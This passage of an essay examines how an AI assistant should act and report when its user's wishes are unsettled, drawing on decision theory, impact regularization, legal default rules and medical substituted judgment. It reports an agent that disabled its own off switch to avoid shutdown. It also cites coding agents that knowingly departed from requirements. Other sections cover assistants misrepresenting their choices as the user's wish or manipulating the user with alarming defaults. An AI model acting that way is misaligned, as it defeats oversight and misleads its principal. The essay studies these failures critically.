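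The opposing argument relies on what you would prefer if you could see inside the boxes. You would be choosing either between A with a dollar and B or between B with a dollar and A, and in both cases you would have no preference. You already know this, so it seems permissible to defer to your better-informed self and take either box. Bales and colleagues defend this conclusion with a principle they call Competitiveness, under which an action is permissible if, in every possible state of the world, its outcome is no worse than those of the alternatives.

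They also deny that the dollar can count as a separate reason. Suppose a charity lets someone who has lost everything in a fire choose between two boxes. A coin toss decides which box gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets one for a casual clothes shop, and she can't rank the vouchers. The right-hand box also contains a dollar. If the casual voucher is on the left, the charity adds a suit to both boxes. She wants the casual voucher together with a suit far more than any other outcome, so she should take the left-hand box. But if she counted each voucher, the suit and the dollar separately, the right-hand box would come out ahead, because it offers the same chance of each voucher and the suit, plus a dollar. The example is a good objection to counting reasons one by one, but it doesn't defeat prospectism, which evaluates whole outcomes.

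Francis and Gustafsson think that deferring to an informed self would also justify irrational choices. Suppose you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. Once you knew how the coin had landed, you would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but it can still be irrational to bet now. Lending is like not betting. On the estimation view, a fully informed Mara would rank either donating or declining above lending, yet at even odds her assistant should lend.

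Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for preferring the gamble with the extra dollar. Suppose one gamble pays A on heads and B on tails, and another pays B on heads and A on tails. You should be indifferent between them, because they offer the same chances of A and B. Adding a dollar to both outcomes of the second gamble makes it better however the coin lands. So, if your preferences are consistent, you should also prefer the improved gamble to the first one. A critic can deny that you should be indifferent between the original gambles when you can't rank A and B. Francis and Gustafsson derive that indifference from simpler cases, using an outcome that is worse than both A and B in every respect, such as eating poison when A and B are an apple and an orange.

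The dispute remains open. *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents an impossibility result that no decision theory for people with such preferences can satisfy all of a handful of constraints, each plausible on its own. Hare himself, in a summary of a later paper, holds that what a person has most reason to do can differ from what a fully informed, benevolent observer would want.

An assistant could face the puzzle in Mara's attic. Suppose she has agreed to give the museum one of two sealed boxes. One holds the letters and the other her grandmother's photographs, but nobody knows which is which. She can't say which she would rather keep, and free copies of whatever she gives away wouldn't settle it. The museum tosses a coin and offers to copy the contents of the left-hand box for her if she gives it that one.

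The assistant should give the museum the left-hand box. Prospectism and Caprice both require this, and Competitiveness permits it. Caprice requires it because, on each sharpening of what Mara would rather keep, the two boxes offer the same chances and the copies are extra. The assistant needs to average only over what is in the boxes, which is an ordinary unknown fact, and not over Mara's possible wishes. If it gave away the other box, Mara might have no complaint after seeing the contents, but the assistant would have passed up the copies for nothing.

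This reasoning depends on even odds. Suppose an old label suggests a five-in-six chance that the left-hand box contains the photographs. Giving that box away would make Mara much more likely to lose the photographs than the letters. Prospectism then permits either choice, because on some ways of completing her preferences, keeping the photographs matters far more than free copies. Bales and colleagues treat this sensitivity to the odds as an objection to prospectism, since in the one-box version you should take the dollar whatever the odds. For an assistant, the sensitivity seems right, because when the odds are uneven, choosing a box also means choosing which of her grandmother's things Mara will probably lose, and she hasn't ranked them.

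## Conservative defaults and what justifies them

In the example of the two sealed boxes, Mara had already agreed to give one away, so her assistant had to pick. More often, an assistant can wait or leave things alone, and its developers may want to make that a standing rule. Under such a conservative default, the assistant takes the cautious, reversible or inactive option whenever it doesn't know what its principal wants, but these can be different actions.

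### Doing nothing, changing nothing and keeping options open

In the letters case, doing nothing means letting midnight pass, which amounts to declining. The letters stay at home, but Mara no longer has an open offer. If the museum would still take the letters next month, she has lost little. If it is about to stop collecting, the assistant's silence has closed that option for good. To keep both options open, the assistant would have to act by writing to ask for more time.

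Now suppose the letters are already at the museum for copying, and the museum will keep them permanently unless it hears otherwise by midnight. Keeping them in the family now requires an email. An assistant that stays silent in both versions is only avoiding action, not protecting either of Mara's possible wishes.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested language models for this habit with 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In one version of a dilemma, a friend will euthanize a badly injured deer only if you tell him to. In the other, he will do it unless you stop him. Anyone who refuses to step in both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and lets it die in the second. Across eight models, the share of dilemmas in which the model refused to step in both times ranged from about 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B.

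These models are small or old, and the researchers had selected dilemmas on which ethical theories disagree. The average rate was about 30% on those dilemmas, but only about 12% on a random sample of the ones they left out. A low rate isn't always a good sign, since Gemini 2.0 Flash chose to step in on both versions of 23% of the dilemmas. Developers could test an assistant the same way, by reversing what silence means and checking whether its answer to the museum changes.

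### Why an estimator would be cautious

On the estimation view, one reason for caution is that most people would want it. Contract law uses defaults of this kind. In *Statutory Default Rules*, Elhauge (2008) gives the example that when a contract doesn't specify when the buyer must pay, courts make payment due on delivery because most parties would want that, whether or not these parties ever thought about it. But a bare majority wouldn't justify declining the museum's request. With a loan available, declining has the highest expected value only if the probability that Mara would want the letters given is below 0.25, which means more than three in four people like her would have to want such letters kept.

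Another reason is that some mistakes are worse than others. In the letters case, though, a wrong donation scores 16 points less than the right answer, and a wrong refusal scores 14 less. If these are the only two options, the assistant should donate when the probability that she would want the letters given is above 16/30, or about 0.53, so these scores barely favour caution. If a mistaken donation scored −30 instead of −10, the threshold would rise to 0.72.

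An estimator can also treat the present state of the world as evidence of what someone wants. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that Alice sends to a purple door, forgetting to mention the vase in the way. Alice has been moving around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which would be surprising if she didn't mind breaking vases. The robot simulates what she would have done in the room under each goal she might have, and favours the goals that make the room's present state likely, so it walks around the vase.

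Shah and colleagues think doing nothing is attractive because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so interference is more likely to spoil things than inaction is. But the same reasoning can favour action. In one of their simulations, a robot saw a basket of apples near some trees, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more. A robot that only avoided changes left the apples on the trees. In a room with a moving toy train, that second robot broke the train to keep it in the same place.

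Later work extended the idea. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of a room as a choice by the people who use it, so an untrodden carpet suggests they want to keep it clean. The system in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) works backwards from what it observes, and in some cases could imitate a simulated robot's skill after seeing a single state.

The inference fails when the person's past actions had no bearing on the matter. Shah and colleagues placed a vase far from any route Alice would take. It would have survived whatever she wanted, so the robot learned nothing from finding it intact and broke it on the way to its goal. Similarly, if Mara's letters have been in the attic since her grandmother died and nobody has asked for them before, they would be there whether she would want them given or kept. Since their being there is equally likely under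 either wish, Bayes' rule leaves the probability at 0.5.

### A measure of low impact

Developers can also penalize an agent for large effects without estimating what anyone wants. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a method called attainable utility preservation. The agent earns a reward for its task but pays a penalty for changing how well it could achieve a set of other goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best total score the agent could expect on goal i after taking action a in situation s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is:

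Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximizes:

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) ÷ Scale(s)

Here R is the reward for the task, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Scale is the sum of the scores Qᵢ(s, ∅), and dividing by it stops the penalty from depending on the units.

Random goals help because goals overlap. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, probably including the one the developers should have specified. In simple grid worlds, five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

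Turner and colleagues also varied the point of comparison. An agent that compared each action with doing nothing at that step passed all five of their tests. An agent that compared the world with its starting state blocked a pallet on its way to a worker, because preserving that state required it to interfere. A third agent compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. It rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back to be destroyed.

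Even the successful version has a problem in the letters case. Suppose it is almost midnight, the museum's offer is about to lapse, and the agent has two other goals, getting the letters into the museum and having them at home. The scores are invented.

| Action | Attainable score, letters in the museum | Attainable score, letters at home | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 2 | 10 | 0 |
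| Ask for more time | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Lend for a year | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Donate | 10 | 0 | 18 |

The method rightly gives donating the largest penalty. But it also penalizes asking for more time, which only preserves an option, because the result differs from what would have happened if the agent had stayed silent. The scale here is 2 + 10 = 12, so with λ at 1 the agent will let the offer lapse unless asking is worth more than half a point to its task. Penalizing only losses would remove this problem, but Turner and colleagues found that an agent with that rule disabled its own off switch, since avoiding shutdown only adds to what an agent can achieve.

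Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, later made the method work in much larger simulated worlds, using a single random goal. But larger simulations don't remove every difficulty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing is a disastrous baseline for a car on a highway. Where small actions have large, unpredictable consequences, a strong penalty on impact may stop an agent from ever acting, and a weak one may not prevent harm. They argue that a measure of impact still needs some notion of which effects are good and which are bad. If they are right, an assistant that limits its impact still needs to know what Mara values.

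*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) acknowledges that a default course of action can turn out badly, but doesn't count the results as the agent's side effects, because the agent didn't cause them. That is hard to accept for an assistant whose job is to answer the mail, since the museum will treat its silence as Mara's answer. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) says that existing measures require an agent to observe the state of its surroundings, which it can't fully do in an open-ended environment. For example, an assistant with access to email can't see what the museum does with a reply.

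### Caution without a hidden wish

If nothing settles what Mara would want, these arguments are much weaker. Other people's wishes are no evidence of a wish she hasn't formed, although they may suggest how she would like an assistant to behave in general. The assistant can't compare the harms of mistakenly donating and mistakenly declining, because neither would go against a wish of hers. Her wishes could be made precise in a way that favors donating or in a way that favors declining, so inaction is no better supported than action.

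Inaction is not neutral either. Elhauge (2002), in *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules*, rejects a general rule that courts should read unclear statutes to change as little as possible, because such a rule favours one side in disputes that the political process is supposed to resolve. A standing rule to keep family papers at home similarly favours privacy over history before Mara has weighed the two.

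One argument for caution still holds, and it supports keeping options open. If the assistant gets an extension from the museum, Mara can choose either answer in the morning. If it donates the letters, she can no longer choose to keep them. This argument doesn't depend on her wanting to keep them, only on the decision being hers. Like the argument for asking her, it applies even when the assistant can predict her answer.

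Reversibility is a demanding standard. In classical planning, as *POLAR* (2026) explains, an action is reversible if further actions can restore the initial state, and later work treats this as a matter of degree. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the principal must be able to restore it alone, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The loan fails the last two because Mara would depend on the museum to return the letters, and nobody could make its readers forget what they had read. She would still own the letters, but she could not restore her grandmother's privacy.

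Waghmare and Sufi sort the actions of AI agents into five classes, and put any message meant for outsiders in the least reversible one, even if the sender can delete it. Software that held back all such messages for approval would also hold back the email asking for more time. With Mara away, midnight would pass before the email was sent. The scheme has no class for that outcome because it rates only what an agent does with its tools. The ratings are also a draft. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of them, working mostly from an AI system's suggestions, agreed with 75, and usually thought the others were too low.

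### When every choice is final or waiting does damage

An assistant can often put off the irreversible part of a task. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), once an agent has taken a step it can't exactly undo, a better model or plan won't remove the burden of reversing it, so the agent should leave such steps until last. Mara's assistant could ask about copies and access rules before it agrees to anything.

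Sometimes the decision can't be postponed. Suppose Mara's attic has to be empty by morning, and a museum and a cousin each want the letters but will take them only permanently. Leaving the decision to her is then no reason to prefer either recipient, and doing nothing would be the worst option, because the letters would be thrown out with the rubbish.

More often the choices are final to different degrees. If the museum will never repeat its offer, declining rules out one option but still lets Mara give the letters to another archive, while donating rules out nearly every alternative. That favours declining, though counting options is a crude test. If this museum holds the other half of the correspondence, losing its offer may matter more than keeping five other archives available.

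Delay can also destroy what it is supposed to protect. If the attic roof leaks, leaving the letters there is neither cautious nor reversible. Every candidate wish would be better served by moving them somewhere dry, so the assistant should arrange that, even if that place is the museum's storeroom.

A smaller loss is harder to judge. Suppose the museum would withdraw its offer of free copies if it had to wait until morning, and that this would make a donation worse on every sharpening without affecting a refusal. The assistant has to weigh the copies against letting Mara choose, and expected value can't measure how much her choice is worth. Her settled wishes about which decisions she makes herself may help. Someone who insists on approving every gift would probably give up the copies, while someone who complains about every question might not.

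### Defaults that make the principal speak

A court following Elhauge's preference-estimating rules tries to satisfy a legislature whose wishes are uncertain. Sometimes a court instead follows his preference-eliciting rules and picks a reading that legislators may well dislike, so that they will pass a law making clear what they want. This works only if legislators are much more likely to correct that reading than the alternative, and if this difference outweighs any weak evidence that the alternative is closer to what they want.

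Elhauge's example is *Hamdan*, in which the US Supreme Court read statutes in favour of detainees at Guantánamo Bay. The detainees had little political influence, so a ruling against them would probably have stood whatever legislators thought of it. The ruling in their favour led to a new statute that made the legislature's position clear. Garrett doubts that judges can make the complex calculations needed to decide when such a rule is appropriate.

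The calculation is easy enough in the letters case, but the result is unattractive. Suppose the assistant can leave Mara a message but can't be sure of a reply. She answers a plain question half the time, and if she doesn't, the assistant lends the letters. At equal probabilities, this is worth:

0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6

The assistant could instead write that it will donate the letters at midnight unless she objects. Suppose this is alarming enough that, if she wants them kept, she will object nine times in ten. The message is then worth:

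0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−10)) = 7.2

So an estimator would try to get Mara's attention by threatening to give away her grandmother's letters. Legislators can override a ruling they dislike, but Mara may be unable to recover letters she lost because her phone was off. The threat can also manipulate her. If she has no view yet, hearing that the letters are about to leave may make her want to keep them, and the assistant would then mistake its own influence for her wish.

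An assistant may still use a default to prompt a decision if the default does no lasting harm before Mara replies. It could get a week's extension, tell her that it will decline on Friday unless she says otherwise, and explain that it set the date to prompt her to choose. She could then see the deadline and easily change it. Using a default this way becomes manipulation if the assistant hides the purpose, makes the default sound worse than it is, or picks the one most likely to provoke the answer it prefers.

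Even an honest prompt to state a wish can burden the principal. *Bond v. United States and Information-Forcing Defaults* compares rules that push people to disclose information with rules that let a chosen third party later fill gaps about which nobody had special knowledge. On any single issue the two conflict, because having a delegate gives people less reason to disclose what they know. Mara took on an assistant partly to avoid dealing with every letter. Making her state a wish is reasonable if she is holding back one that matters. If she has none, she has nothing to disclose, and she may have delegated for just such a case.

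Ayres (2012), in *Regulating Opt-Out*, asks how hard it should be to replace a default, and weighs the effort of changing it against the consequences of errors and any harm to other people. For Mara, a one-word reply should be enough to refuse the museum. Giving the letters away might reasonably require a second confirmation, especially if they contain other people's secrets.

### Falling back on a person's interests

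Medicine has a default for patients who can't decide and whose wishes nobody can work out. *Clarifying substituted judgement*, by Phillips and Wendler, describes the usual order. The people deciding for a patient first follow her own instructions. If she left none that apply, they use substituted judgment, which means trying to decide as she would have. This is often guesswork. In scenarios with a large change in the patient's health, the people deciding predicted her choice only slightly better than chance.

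The next step is to ask what would be good for her. Andersson and Johansson explain in *Substituted decision making and the dispositional choice account* that one influential version of this best-interests standard relies on what any reasonable person would want, such as freedom from pain and the recovery of physical and mental abilities. Canadian law falls back on the standard when a patient's earlier wishes are unknown. Britain's Mental Capacity Act of 2005 applies it from the start, but counts what the patient would have wanted as part of the patient's best interests.

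Doctors and philosophers also disagree about patients who never formed the relevant preferences, such as newborns. Andersson and Johansson report that the philosophers Dan Brock and Allen Buchanan consider it incoherent to ask what such a patient would have decided, rather than merely impossible to know. Andersson and Johansson reply that the patient might still have had some preference if she had been able to decide, even if nobody could know what it was. The first position resembles the no-answer view and the second resembles the estimation view, although Mara, unlike a newborn, has a lifetime of settled values.

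An assistant could use the same fallback where people's interests are fairly uniform. If Mara has never thought about an odd request for her bank details, the assistant can refuse because disclosing them would endanger her money. Family letters are different because reasonable people's interests in them vary widely. Before the nineteenth-century property cases that gave rise to substituted judgment, according to Phillips and Wendler, English courts could spend an incapacitated owner's property only for the owner's own benefit, even when the owner would clearly have wanted to help close relatives in need. An assistant that considered only what benefited Mara would have the same bias against generosity and would hardly ever donate anything.

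Phillips and Wendler suggest a better model, the "endorsed life" approach. The people deciding for a patient choose whatever best promotes the kind of life she valued, including the influence she wanted to have on other people. This approach also suits an unsettled wish, because it relies on values the person actually held and doesn't require guessing what she would say now.

Medicine needs a fallback of this kind because some patients will never be able to decide for themselves again. Mara will be back in the morning, so her assistant should normally leave the choice to her rather than rely on its own idea of how her life should go. If the attic must be empty by then, the approach can help the assistant choose between the museum and the cousin. It would favour the cousin if Mara had spent years organizing family reunions, or the museum if she had spent years volunteering at a local archive.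 If she had done both with equal enthusiasm, the approach would not settle the choice, and the assistant would still have to make one.

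## Saying that the AI made the choice

After the assistant answers the museum, it has to tell Mara what it did and why. Suppose it estimated an 80% chance that she would want the letters donated, and donated them. It could write, "I judged it 80% likely that you would want this," or "You had not settled this, so I chose." Both messages report the same donation, but only the first suggests that the assistant acted on a wish of Mara's.

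### The honesty argument

One can argue that if Mara had no wish, honesty requires the "I chose" message:

1. The 80% message presupposes that there was something Mara would have wanted.
2. If there was no such wish, the message presents the assistant's choice as hers.
3. An assistant should not present its own choices as its principal's.
4. So if Mara had no wish, the assistant owes her the "I chose" message.

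"There is an 80% chance that your brother is at home" presupposes, or takes for granted, that you have a brother, and the percentage doesn't make that any less definite. Read in the ordinary way, the 80% message also presupposes that there is a wish.

But "you would want this" can also be a forecast of what Mara would say if asked, which doesn't require her to have a wish already. If the assistant means this, it can write, "I thought you would probably say yes if I asked you at breakfast." That is honest on either view and makes clear that nobody asked her.

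By writing "I judged", the assistant admits that it made the choice, so the claim that the message presents the choice as Mara's is too strong. When a daughter tells doctors that her father would have refused surgery, everyone understands that she is deciding and that she is attributing the reason to him. In the 80% message, the assistant likewise attributes the reason for the donation to Mara. This is still misleading if she had no wish, and she may be slower to question a donation that seems to follow from her own character.

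The conclusion also needs more than a ban on misleading statements. The assistant could write only "I have donated the letters", which misleads nobody about her wishes. It owes her more only if an agent also has a duty to inform its principal of whatever she needs to know to accept or reverse what it did. That is a reasonable thing to expect of an agent.

The "I chose" message can also be false, because "you had not settled this" is a claim about Mara. If she recorded a decision in the diary in her locked drawer, the claim is false, and an epistemicist would probably say that it is false every time. The assistant should state only what it knows: "I found nothing that showed what you wanted, so I chose to donate the letters." This is true whether her wish was hidden or unformed.

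### A percentage for an unsettled question

People form some preferences only while deciding, such as how much extra they would pay for a slightly more attractive toaster (an example from Fortune, 2021). Mara's wish may be one of these, and if so, it is unclear what the 80% is the probability of.

The figure might combine ordinary uncertainty with indeterminacy. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that Mara has decided to give the letters away, a 10% chance that she has decided to keep them, and a 20% chance that she has no settled wish. To report a single probability that she would want them given away, the assistant has to decide how to count the 20%.

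| What the assistant does with the 20% | Probability it reports | Answer with the highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as a wish to keep the letters | 70% | Lend |
| Splits it evenly | 80% | Donate |
| Leaves it out and rescales the rest | 87.5% | Donate |
| Counts it as a wish to give the letters | 90% | Donate |

The 80% therefore depends partly on how the assistant chose to count. That choice matters here because at 70% the assistant would have lent the letters, while at 80% it gives them away for good. An honest message would mention the one-in-five chance that Mara had never settled the question. If the assistant were sure she had never settled it, the whole percentage would come from the counting method.

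If people say yes about 80% of the time when the assistant puts the chance at 80%, its forecasts are well calibrated, and it can honestly report them as forecasts of replies. A developer might cite this track record to defend the number, but it doesn't show that anyone had a wish before replying. The record is also a poor test if the assistant acts first, because Mara will have just learned that the letters are gone when she replies.

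### What Mara can do with each message

On the estimation view, disclosure lets Mara correct a mistake about her, but she needs to see the evidence as well as the estimate. If the assistant mentions the scans she sent to a historian, she can reply that she sent them as a favour to a friend and has never cared much about archives. The assistant should then lower its estimate for similar requests. Her correction is useful even if it comes too late to save these letters.

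On the no-answer view, there is no mistake about her wish for her to correct. Disclosure lets her reverse the choice or ratify it, meaning that she approves it afterwards and takes it on as her own. She can't reverse a donation that the museum refuses to undo, so disclosure is worth much more to her if the assistant has kept her options open.

*Prediction and Decision* (2026), a philosophy paper, pairs prediction with explanation and decision with justification. The same distinction applies if Mara asks "why?" about either message. If the assistant reported an estimate, it should explain what made it think she would want the donation. If it reported a choice, it should justify the donation itself, for example by pointing to the letters' value to historians. Saying that she seemed like the type to donate would explain the estimate but would not justify the choice.

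The messages also differ in who seems responsible. If the donation turns out badly, the 80% message makes it look like an honest misreading of Mara. The "I chose" message makes clear that the decision didn't come from her, but "I" doesn't do much to identify who is responsible, since the speaker is software that can't compensate anyone and loses nothing by apologizing. If the assistant gave the letters away because its developers had trained it to favour generous replies, Mara should be able to find that out. If the message said "I chose, following my default for requests from public institutions", she would know whom to complain to.

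### Approval after the fact

Suppose Mara reads the message and writes back that she is glad. An estimator would count this as evidence that she would have wanted the donation all along, but it may be weak evidence. People often come to accept what has already happened, and the museum has probably sent a thank-you note, which could also make her feel better about the donation.

Suppose she would approve with probability 0.95 if she would have wanted the letters given, and with probability 0.6 if she would have wanted them kept. Starting from 0.8, Bayes' rule gives these results:

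If she approves, the probability becomes (0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.86.

If she objects, it becomes (0.8 × 0.05) ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.33.

Her approval hardly changes the estimate, but an objection would overturn it. An assistant that treats every "fine, thanks" as confirmation will become far too sure that it understands her.

On the no-answer view, Mara's approval at breakfast can settle the matter from then on, but it can't show what she wanted at midnight. She might have been just as glad to hear that the letters were still in the attic. The assistant can't test this on her, since she can only wake up to one answer. Developers could test it across many users by randomizing small, reversible choices. If 85% of people approved when the assistant accepted an invitation and 85% of a similar group approved when it declined, at least 70% would have approved either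 way. For those people, approval would be almost no evidence of an earlier wish.

The wording of the message can also help produce the approval. If the assistant tells Mara that she is 80% likely to want the letters in a museum, it flatters her by implying that she is generous, and she may accept the donation partly to live up to that image. She would also be approving the donation as something done to follow her wish, when the assistant had made its own choice. Under American agency law, a principal who ratifies an act without knowing the material facts can generally disown the ratification. Whose choice it was seems material, so Mara needs to know that before her approval can count for much.

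### Unstated choices in code

The same problem is easier to measure in programming. A request for a function that computes the volume of a sphere from its radius doesn't specify how to handle a negative radius. A model that writes the function has to choose, and nothing in the finished code marks where it did. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) studied 40 small tasks, each with one open point and two defensible ways to settle it. These points were designed to have no correct answer until a person supplies one, so this is a rare benchmark built on the no-answer view.

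Ordinary checks often missed the choice. Three models wrote 600 sets of tests from the same requests, and 42.7% of the sets contained no test that could tell the two ways apart. When a model reviewed finished programs for possible departures from the user's intent, it named the open point in only 4 of 30 reviews. Reviews of the original request found it every time, but they typically listed seven points, and only 17.3% of all the points listed concerned it. Running a model again may not expose the choice either. Mitsui cites work by Richter and Papadakis, who found that models tend to stick to one reading of a request.

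Mitsui's remedy is a record called a decision pin. A model identifies an open point, writes two throwaway programs that settle it differently, and runs them to find an input for which they give different results. For the sphere, a radius of −2 works because one program reports an error and the other returns −33.51, whereas both give the same answer for a radius of 3.5. A person picks the result they want, and the pin stores the open point, the input and that result.

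With each of two models, the procedure found an input that separated the two readings for 37 of the 40 tasks. The pin captured the intended point for 34 tasks with one model and 36 with the other. When Mitsui gave the models the pins, all 210 programs they wrote matched the recorded result. A written rule worked just as well if it stated exactly which cases it covered, but a pin has the advantage that anyone can later run it as a test.

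That advantage showed when a recorded decision conflicted with a vaguer rule. The decision let a function accept fractional numbers, so an input of 3.5 should have returned 29.75. The rule required an error for any invalid input. Both models treated 3.5 as invalid and rejected it. Neither detected the conflict in five attempts at comparing the wording of the rules, but running the recorded case exposed it immediately. The study used tiny functions, and Mitsui didn't measure how much work these choices take people or whether a pin can carry over to a new situation. An assistant that handles letters would need it to carry over, since each museum's request is different.

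In other cases the request does settle the matter, but the agent finds a reason not to follow it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe agents that consider a design that meets a requirement, then choose one that doesn't, based on a premise the task never stated. In one example, the agent was supposed to use new data to repair failed fields while preserving the fields that had already worked. It chose a design that could overwrite the working fields, noting that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". Its program failed two of 69 tests.

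Wang and Zhang asked agents to report such choices before writing any code. Two models produced these counts across 113 long programming tasks:

| Premise the agent added | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement can mean something else | 36 | 77 |
| Some of the cases it covers won't arise | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| It conflicts with another requirement | 13 | 23 |
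| Total | 90 | 227 |

The counts measure what the agents reported, including some choices they were still unsure about, rather than confirmed failures. Two AI systems sorted the reports, and a researcher checked only the ones the systems disagreed about.

To get the reports, Wang and Zhang told the agent that it was advising the people who maintain the task description, and asked where it had concluded that a requirement could be handled differently. They then had it check each reported choice against the original text. Over four runs, this raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average success rate from 44.25% to 50.22%. In a single run, the full method reached 49.6%, but without the adviser role it reached only 43.4%, the same as the unmodified agent. That is a difference of seven tasks out of 113, so the evidence that the role matters is suggestive at best. (The request didn't really come from the maintainers,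 and the next message admitted this and apologized.)

Still, the result fits the worrying explanation that an agent sees nothing to disclose in a premise it has already accepted. An assistant that had come to assume old letters belong in archives could sincerely send Mara the 80% message. A rule requiring it to disclose its choices won't help much if it doesn't recognize them as choices.

The message "you left this open, so I chose" is accurate in Mitsui's cases but would be false in Wang and Zhang's. Suppose Mara had told her assistant never to give away family papers, and it decided that a permanent loan didn't count as giving. It should then admit to her that it had departed from her instruction, because saying "you had not settled this" would hide that.

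### What developers' rules say about gaps

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version is based on faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks for good judgment in situations that instructions don't explicitly address.

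Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes guidance that comes close to describing the difference between the two messages. It warns against following instructions only literally and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. A model may raise considerations that could change a user's mind, for instance before she sends an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". Under this rule, an assistant could not present an 80% forecast as Mara's decision.

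The rule separates predictions from decisions, which is not quite the same as separating unknown wishes from unsettled ones. Mara could have a firm wish about the letters without having made a decision, and the rule would treat her like someone with no wish. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Mowshowitz reports that a model should cover all the likely readings of an ambiguous request if it can, check with the user when she might not endorse the request on reflection, and otherwise seek clarification or offer a safer alternative. The advice to state assumptions is older. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, also by Mowshowitz, lists it among the guidelines of the 2025 version, along with asking clarifying questions when appropriate. Guidelines are the weakest kind of rule in the Spec, and context alone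 can override them. In a passage on misaligned goals, OpenAI's October 2025 version also told the assistant to work out which of its actions depended on assumptions about the user's goals. Doing so helps the assistant write an honest message, because it has to notice an assumption before it can state it.

Two of the 2026 changes affect how much the assistant would tell Mara. OpenAI let users override the duty to control and communicate side effects, so she could ask for fewer reports. It also added guidance on memories and earlier conversations, which Mowshowitz summarizes as using them silently or naturally where possible. This makes sense for a settled preference, such as a dislike of exclamation marks, but less sense if the assistant uses a two-year-old message about photographs to decide what happens to the letters, because Mara can't correct an inference she never sees.

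For long tasks without supervision, Anthropic's constitution suggests that Claude find a way to put a question to a person, or make its choices clear and reversible, so that it can keep working. This advice suits both views, and making a choice clear lets Mara see it. But Claude's general instruction to look for the most plausible reading of what its principals want assumes that there is a wish to interpret. The constitution also warns that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe, which gives Claude a reason to act on whatever reading it finds.

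Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal covered in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. That ranking would favour leaving the letters for Mara to decide. However, it deals with rules that prevent a model from finishing a task, and the instructions in the letters case don't cover this decision.

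None of these provisions distinguishes how an assistant should report a guess about a hidden wish from how it should report a choice made where there was no wish. Published rules also describe intended behavior, which models may not match. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

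### How much to disclose

An assistant that reported every choice would overwhelm its user. To answer one museum, it has to choose a greeting, a tone, a length and a time to send the email, and Mara has probably never formed a wish about most of these. If she had to read 100 notices a day at ten seconds each, she would spend nearly 17 minutes on them, and the one about her grandmother's letters would be easy to miss. Mitsui's reviews of requests had the same fault on a smaller scale, since they always included the point that mattered but buried it among others.

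Saying nothing has a drawback too, because people don't reliably notice when they hand over their decisions. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied people who treat language models as authorities on subjective personal questions, such as whether a relationship is right for them. In 68,000 prompts from public datasets, this use grew between 2023 and 2026. The study also examined about 140,000 prompts from the histories of another 52 people, who donated them. These people were often unaware that they used AI this way, and were dissatisfied when the researchers' tool showed them. The tool's description may have caused some of the dissatisfaction, but it could hardly have caused the lack of awareness. Unlike these people, Mara didn't type the question herself, so she might never learn that there was one.

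The donors averaged about 2,700 prompts each, so they were reacting to an overview, not a notice after every prompt. An assistant could likewise log its choices where Mara can look them up, send her a short summary now and then, and write to her at once only when a different choice would have made a real difference to her or someone else, especially if it will soon be too late to change the choice. If one answer is best on every candidate wish, the assistant has nothing to disclose and can leave it out of the summary.

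The log has to be specific to be of any use. "I made some assumptions about your preferences" is the equivalent of testing the sphere function with a radius of 3.5, because it would be true whatever the assistant had done. If the assistant lent the letters, a useful entry might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry in the letters case |
|---|---|
| Open question | Whether the museum may have your grandmother's letters |
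| What you had said | You asked me to handle your correspondence. I found nothing about these letters. |
| Answers I considered | Donate, decline or lend for a year |
| Who chose, and what | I chose the one-year loan. |
| Reason | The museum needed an answer by midnight, I couldn't reach you, and you still own the letters. |
| How to change it | The museum collects the letters on Friday. Tell me before then if you want to cancel. |
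| What it covers | This request only |

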